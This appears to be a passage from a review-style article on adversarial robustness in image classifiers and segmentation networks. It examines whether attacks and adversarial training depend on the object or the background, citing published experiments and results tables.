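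The object and the background are often vulnerable in the same pictures. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the success rates for the two regions add up to 59.8%, but only 43.4% of the pictures were vulnerable at all. If the search had found every vulnerable pixel, 16.4% of the pictures would have had one in each region. That is 90% of the pictures with a vulnerable background pixel, so the network was probably easy to fool on most of these pictures anyway.

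The search missed some vulnerable pixels, however. A five-pixel attack can do anything a three-pixel attack can, but it succeeded less often on the background of these pictures, at 48.2% instead of 51.4%. Wang and colleagues also searched separately for a change to each of the nine wrong labels. Counting a picture as vulnerable if any of the nine searches succeeded raised the five-pixel rate from 48.2% to 66.8% for the background and from 79.0% to 90.6% for the object. The gap shrank from 31 to 24 percentage points, so a weak search exaggerates the difference between the regions.

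### When only the background changes

The background part of Menn and colleagues' perturbations did fairly little damage, but an attack designed for the background can be very effective. In *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification*, Rothberg, Chen and colleagues (2019) altered nine photographs by changing only the pixels outside a box around the object, on average about half of the image. Before the attack, an Inception v3 network labelled eight of them correctly. Afterwards, the correct class was not among its ten most likely answers for any of them, and its average confidence in that class fell from 71% to 0.02%.

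Nine pictures are too few to estimate a success rate, and Rothberg and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic boxes were imperfect. In a larger test on CIFAR-10, changes to the background lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 59.3%. The CIFAR-10 experiments seem to have protected the middle of each picture instead of a carefully outlined object, so some changes may have fallen on objects that reached the edge.

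Networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations can still be vulnerable to changes in the background. In *Towards Robustness Against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020) defeated networks trained against ordinary attacks by allowing larger changes in the background than in the foreground. For ordinary photographs, they defined the foreground as the area where a model of human gaze predicted people would look. This area covered about 50% to 60% of the picture, so it isn't equivalent to an object mask.

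A large change to the background can test a network without obscuring the object. Tong and colleagues show a picture of bears in which a strong perturbation on the animals makes them harder to recognise, while one of the same strength in the background leaves them obvious. A network that mislabels the picture with the perturbed background is clearly making a mistake, whereas perturbing the bears themselves may have destroyed real evidence.

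These attacks show that a network responds to the background, but not that it normally relies on the background. In the imagined example, the attack works by adding an airliner-like texture to the original photograph. A network could react to that texture even if it always ignored the sea in ordinary photographs. Replacing the background with other natural backgrounds is a better test of what the network normally uses.

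A background can also mislead a network without any attack. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on unaltered pictures. In about 3% of its predictions, it gave the same wrong answer for the full picture as for the background alone, but recognised the object when they replaced the background with a random one.

### Foreground and background in segmentation networks

In research on segmentation networks, which label every pixel, "attacking the foreground" can mean either changing only foreground pixels or changing any pixels to make the network mislabel foreground pixels.

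*Query-Only Prompt-Agnostic Attacks on Visual In-Context Learning* (2026) describes attacks of the first kind. It dilates the foreground region before confining the perturbation to it, so the boundary band counts as foreground. The region comes from the attacked model's output instead of an annotation, so mistakes in that output also affect where the perturbation goes.

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, seem to use the second meaning. They found that perturbations optimised against the labels of foreground pixels did more damage than those optimised against all labels. They attribute this to foreground pixels containing important information and lying near boundaries.

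The metric may explain part of Song and colleagues' result. They measured damage by the mean IoU over all classes, and the background is only one of the 21 classes in PASCAL VOC. If an attack reduced the IoU of every object class to zero and left the background at 75%, the mean would be 3.6%, although most of the pixels could still have the right label. An attack that concentrates on objects therefore has an advantage under this metric, even if it changes fewer labels.

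Accuracy over all pixels can hide damage to objects. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, ran ten attacks on each picture and kept the most damaging result. One network trained to resist attacks still labelled 46% of all VOC pixels correctly, but only 9% of the pixels whose true label was not background. Small objects were also often easier to attack than large ones, which both pixel accuracy and the mean IoU over classes tend to hide. Halmosi and colleagues recommend also calculating the mean IoU for each picture and averaging over pictures.

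The background can help protect a segmentation network. In *SegTrans* (2025), attacks succeeded considerably more often on pictures whose background had been replaced with black. Song and colleagues suggest this is because these networks use a pixel's surroundings to correct errors in its label. But black surroundings are also unfamiliar to a network trained on ordinary photographs, and that alone may make it easier to fool.

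## Does adversarial training make a network rely more on the object?

Adversarial training attacks each training picture before the network learns from it. The standard version, from Mądry and colleagues, looks for the weights that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} L(x + \delta)\Big],$$

which is the average loss after the most damaging perturbation within the size limit. A larger $\varepsilon$ means stronger training. Since the object part of a perturbation usually does most of the damage, we might expect this training to change how much a network relies on the object, but the evidence conflicts on the direction. The gradients of adversarially trained networks look more like the object. Yet when researchers alter the object or the background, these networks often turn out to rely more on the background than ordinary networks do.

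### Gradients that look like the object

The plain gradient map of an ordinary network is speckled. In an adversarially trained network it often traces shapes that a person would recognise, and researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) credits the observation to Tsipras and colleagues (2019). In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), the gradients of adversarially trained networks traced the eyes, nose, mouth and contours of faces. Because of this alignment, *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained networks to measure distances between images.

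One explanation is that ordinary training hardly constrains the gradient. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* cites a 2021 result that an ordinary classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily while its loss and accuracy stay the same. Under adversarial training, the gradient affects the loss because the attacks are computed from it. But this constrains the gradient only partly, since adding the same amount to every class score leaves the probabilities, the loss and the attack unchanged. If we added ten times the brightness of one corner to both scores of the imagined ship network, no label would change, but the gradient map for "ship" would light up in that corner.

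Etmann and colleagues (2019) linked robustness to the alignment between an image $x$ and the gradient $g$, which they measured as

$$\frac{|x \cdot g|}{\lVert g \rVert_2}.$$

*On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (Mangla, Singh and Balasubramanian, 2020) summarises the result as showing that alignment always rises with robustness in a linear model, but that there is only a loose bound for neural networks. In the linear case, if the score is $w \cdot x$ and the label changes when it reaches zero, the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the label has length $|w \cdot x| / \lVert w \rVert_2$. The gradient is $w$, so this length equals the alignment.

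Nothing in the formula refers to the object. Suppose a picture has 100 values, all equal to 0.5, and 20 of them are on the object. One linear network gives those 20 values equal weight and the rest zero weight, and another gives all 100 equal weight.

| | Object values only | All values |
|---|---|---|
| Object share of the gradient | 100% | 20% |
| Alignment, and smallest ℓ2 perturbation | 2.2 | 5.0 |
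| Smallest ℓ∞ perturbation | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The second network has the better alignment and is harder to attack under ℓ2, although its object share is at the chance level.

### How much of the gradient lies on the object?

*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* used bounding boxes to measure where the gradients fall in 1,500 ImageNet pictures. The table shows the share of saliency inside the box for an ordinary ResNet-50 and for one trained against ℓ2 perturbations with $\varepsilon$ = 3. The last method in the table is a version of Integrated Gradients that starts from a nearby adversarial example instead of a blank image.

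| Saliency method | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Boundary-based Integrated Gradients | 0.54 | 0.74 |

The share rises with every method, but the chance level may be about 0.5. The paper also reports an overlap of 0.33 between the box and the pixels with a positive gradient. If this overlap is an IoU, it equals the value expected from a map with random signs when the box covers half the picture. The ordinary network's plain gradient would then be no better than chance.

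The paper attributes the improvement to smoother decision boundaries, the places where the label changes. It compares the gradient at each picture with the gradient at the closest adversarial example found. The average ℓ2 distance between the two was 8.48 for the ordinary network and 0.41 for the adversarially trained one. Some of this drop may come from smaller gradients, which would shorten the distance even if their directions differed just as much.

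*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) measured resemblance to natural images differently, by comparing the main directions in which natural images vary with those in which a network's own image categories vary. Agreement was at chance for ordinary networks and only slightly higher for the most robust ones.

Some of the evidence for better maps comes from visual inspection alone. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish three kinds of skin lesion and judged by eye whether its maps highlighted the lesion. Maps from the adversarially trained versions looked sharper and lay mostly on the lesion, although some highlighted hairs or dark regions. The maps also changed considerably with $\varepsilon$, and the researchers chose the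 most coherent ones by their own judgement. They rejected existing metrics because these alter the picture, which they thought unsuitable for adversarially trained networks. That objection doesn't apply to the object share, because it only needs an outline of the lesion. A comparison with a central blob would also be useful, because they cropped every photograph to its centre.

### More reliance on the background

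The RIVAL10 experiment by Moayeri and colleagues suggests the opposite. A ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50, adversarially trained against ℓ2 perturbations with $\varepsilon$ = 3, had the lowest relative foreground sensitivity (RFS), well below ordinary ResNets, and did badly on grey backgrounds.

Training strength seemed to matter little, but the experiment compared only $\varepsilon$ = 1 and $\varepsilon$ = 3. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022), a larger study with two of the same authors, tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, with five strengths each for ℓ2 and ℓ∞. RFS clearly fell as the ℓ2 training became stronger.

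They also swapped backgrounds, which avoids the question of whether noise is a fair test. On ImageNet-9, they measured the gap in accuracy between images with same-class backgrounds and images with random-class backgrounds. On Waterbirds, they measured the gap between birds on their usual backgrounds and birds on the wrong ones. The table shows how many adversarially trained networks had a larger gap than the ordinary network of the same design.

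| Test | ℓ2 training | ℓ∞ training |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Random backgrounds lowered the ImageNet-9 accuracy of a ResNet-50 with the strongest ℓ2 training by 18.9% of its value, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50. The evidence that ℓ∞ training increases reliance on the background is much weaker. ℓ∞ training lowered RFS on RIVAL10 but did not consistently lower a similar score on Salient ImageNet, a larger dataset in which important regions were marked with the help of saliency maps.

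Lower accuracy might explain part of the effect. The strongest ℓ2 training reduced the ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 75.8% to 56.1%, and *Corner Cases* notes that Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate networks rely less on backgrounds. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi partly addressed this with two other datasets. On pictures with blur, noise and similar damage, adversarially trained networks kept about the same fraction of their ImageNet accuracy as ordinary ones. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual settings, they kept less. But ObjectNet also changes the objects' rotation and the viewpoint, so its results don't isolate the effect of the background. A better control would compare networks with similar accuracy, such as an ordinary ResNet-18, which scores 69.8% on ImageNet, and a ResNet-50 trained with $\varepsilon$ = 1, which scores 70.4%, though their designs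 also differ.

### Why resisting attacks can favour the background

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi explain the result with a linear model that predicts a number $y$. Some of its inputs, the core features, determine $y$, while others, the spurious features, are only correlated with the core ones. If $\theta$ is the list of weights, the worst perturbation raises the squared error to

$$\big(|y - \theta \cdot x| + \varepsilon \lVert \theta \rVert_q\big)^2.$$

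$\lVert \theta \rVert_q$ is the ℓ2 norm of the weights for an ℓ2 attack and the sum of their absolute values for an ℓ∞ attack. Adversarial training favors weights that keep this norm small. Splitting one weight of 1 into two weights of 0.5 lowers the ℓ2 norm from 1 to 0.71, but leaves the sum of absolute values at 1. Moving some weight to the background can therefore weaken an ℓ2 attack, because the attacker has to spread a limited perturbation over more features. It doesn't weaken an ℓ∞ attack, because the attacker can already change every feature by $\varepsilon$.

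The example with 100 values shows the same difference. Using all the values more than doubled the smallest successful ℓ2 perturbation but left the ℓ∞ one at 0.5. If the background values were 0.8 instead of 0.5, using all the values would raise the smallest successful ℓ∞ perturbation to 0.74. This matches the paper's finding that ℓ∞ training favours spurious features only when they have a larger scale than the core features.

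The model is much simpler than an image classifier. It assumes that core and spurious features are separate inputs, and it doesn't explain why some networks with ℓ∞ training relied on backgrounds less than ordinary networks did.

An experiment on CIFAR-10 supports the idea that a misleading cue can make a network harder to attack. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi tinted most pictures from five classes red and most from the other five green, then trained ordinary ResNet-18s on them. On test pictures with the same tints, the networks were more accurate under attack when the tint had matched the class more reliably. The gain under attack was up to four times the gain on clean pictures. The tint raised one colour channel by 0.25, about eight times the 8/255 limit common in attacks on CIFAR-10, so a small perturbation could not easily remove it.

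### Can both results be right?

A network's gradient can move onto the object without any change in what the network relies on. On BlockMNIST, adversarial training removed the highlight from a block that ordinary networks already ignored. The box measurements suggest something similar for photographs. SmoothGrad, which doesn't change the network, raised the ordinary ResNet-50's share from 0.47 to 0.55, more than half the way to the adversarially trained network's 0.60.

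The tests also use changes of very different sizes. At RIVAL10's lowest noise level, noise on half of a 224 × 224 picture has an ℓ2 norm of about 32, while the adversarial training allowed a norm of 3. The gradient describes even smaller changes, and a network could ignore changes that small in the background and still need it, like the imagined ship network. Nobody has shown how much of the conflict this difference in size explains, but it can't fully explain the low RFS, because swapping the backgrounds led to the same conclusion for ℓ2 training.

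Adversarially trained networks may also favour large, smooth regions such as sky or water, which a small perturbation can't easily disguise. Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, found that these networks use larger-scale patterns and rely less on fine texture. The tint experiment fits this too. But a ship's hull is also large and smooth, so the link to backgrounds is still conjecture. Comparing RFS between pictures with smooth backgrounds and pictures with textured ones would test it.

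Finally, the result might apply only to older networks. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi found broadly the same pattern in six other designs, including VGG and DenseNet, so it isn't specific to ordinary ResNets. But all of these are convolutional networks from before 2023, and neither study tested an adversarially trained transformer. The training pictures may also matter more than the design or the training method, as a study cited in *Corner Cases* found for spurious features in general.

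### Adding masks to adversarial training

Several methods give the network information about the object during adversarial training. The simplest is to remove the background. Vaishnavi, Cong and colleagues (2019), in *Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?*, used COCO's masks to paint it black before training and testing. With adversarial training, this raised a VGG-19's accuracy from 61.5% to 72.9% on clean pictures and from 30.8% to 53.6% under PGD. The network could use only the object and its outline. However, the comparison is unfair because the attacker could change only the object's pixels, about 56% of the picture. Attacking the same pixels in the ordinary pictures would show how much of the improvement comes from giving the attacker fewer pixels to change. The method also needs a correct mask for every new picture.

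Mangla and colleagues used masks to imitate an adversarial attack without computing one. Early in training, their method moves most colour values up or down at random by 8/255. Later, it uses the mask to choose the direction for more of the values, darkening the object and brightening the background. After 50 of the 200 training rounds, only about 8% of the values still move at random.

On Flower-17, a dataset of flower photographs with masks, this method raised accuracy under a PGD attack with a limit of 3/255 from 34.2% to 38.9%. Random noise alone raised it to 36.2%. Standard adversarial training alone reached 70.3%, and adding the masks raised this to 75.0%. Adding random noise instead of the masks gave 72.7%, about half of that gain. With the bounding boxes of Tiny ImageNet, the method without standard adversarial training reached 0.8%, no better than noise. Training with masks taken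 from other pictures would show whether the object's position matters.

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) leave the object unperturbed during training so that the network can still learn from the object's fine details. An earlier method, PART, instead reduces the perturbation outside the important regions. Friendly adversarial training (FAT) uses no masks and applies the weakest perturbation that still causes an error. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on CUB under AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that could change any pixel.

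| Training | Clean | Limit 1/255 | Limit 4/255 | Limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Standard adversarial | 34.6% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 4.6% |
| PART | 46.7% | 38.0% | 17.5% | 4.2% |
| Bird unperturbed (masks) | 52.3% | 42.7% | 19.6% | 5.0% |
| Important pixels unperturbed (gradient maps) | 57.2% | 44.0% | 13.7% | 1.6% |
| FAT | 53.2% | 44.0% | 20.9% | 5.6% |

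Protecting the bird is clearly better than standard adversarial training, but FAT does slightly better at every limit and needs no masks. PART also improves accuracy on clean pictures, although it protects the opposite region. All three weaken the training perturbations in some way, which may matter more than where the remaining perturbation falls. Protecting a region of the same size and shape elsewhere in the picture would test this.

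The gradient maps, which sometimes include background objects such as a hummingbird feeder, led to higher accuracy on clean pictures than the bird masks did, but lower accuracy under strong attacks. Some of the extra accuracy on clean pictures may therefore come from the background.

Some training methods use inverse adversarial examples as targets. These are pictures altered to make the network more confident in the right label, but Grad-CAM maps suggest that they shift its attention to the background. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment* (2024, later an ICCV 2025 paper) proposes a method called DHAT to address this. DHAT computes the class scores for the background alone and subtracts them from the target. It also penalises overlap between the remaining scores and those of the background.

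On CIFAR-10, using Grad-CAM to separate object from background raised a WideResNet's accuracy from 82.9% to 84.0% on clean images and from 52.2% to 53.1% under AutoAttack. Using Segment Anything instead raised the two accuracies to 85.7% and 56.4%, so better masks seem to help.

Some of the other published results for DHAT need checking because they show a pattern that independent measurements would almost never produce. In a comparison of seven training methods on CIFAR-10 with extra generated images, the WideResNet's accuracy under AutoAttack is exactly 2.50 percentage points higher than the ResNet-18's for every method.

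Removing all influence of the background can also discard real evidence. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) uses a similar penalty but relaxes it when the background's role is clear.

None of these papers appears to have used masks to measure the object share before and after training. Accuracy under attack can't replace that measurement, because the tint experiment shows that a misleading cue can also raise accuracy under attack. Even a higher object share might only reflect cleaner gradients. Testing Redgrave and Czajka's networks on Waterbirds would show more directly whether protecting the bird during training makes a network rely on the bird.
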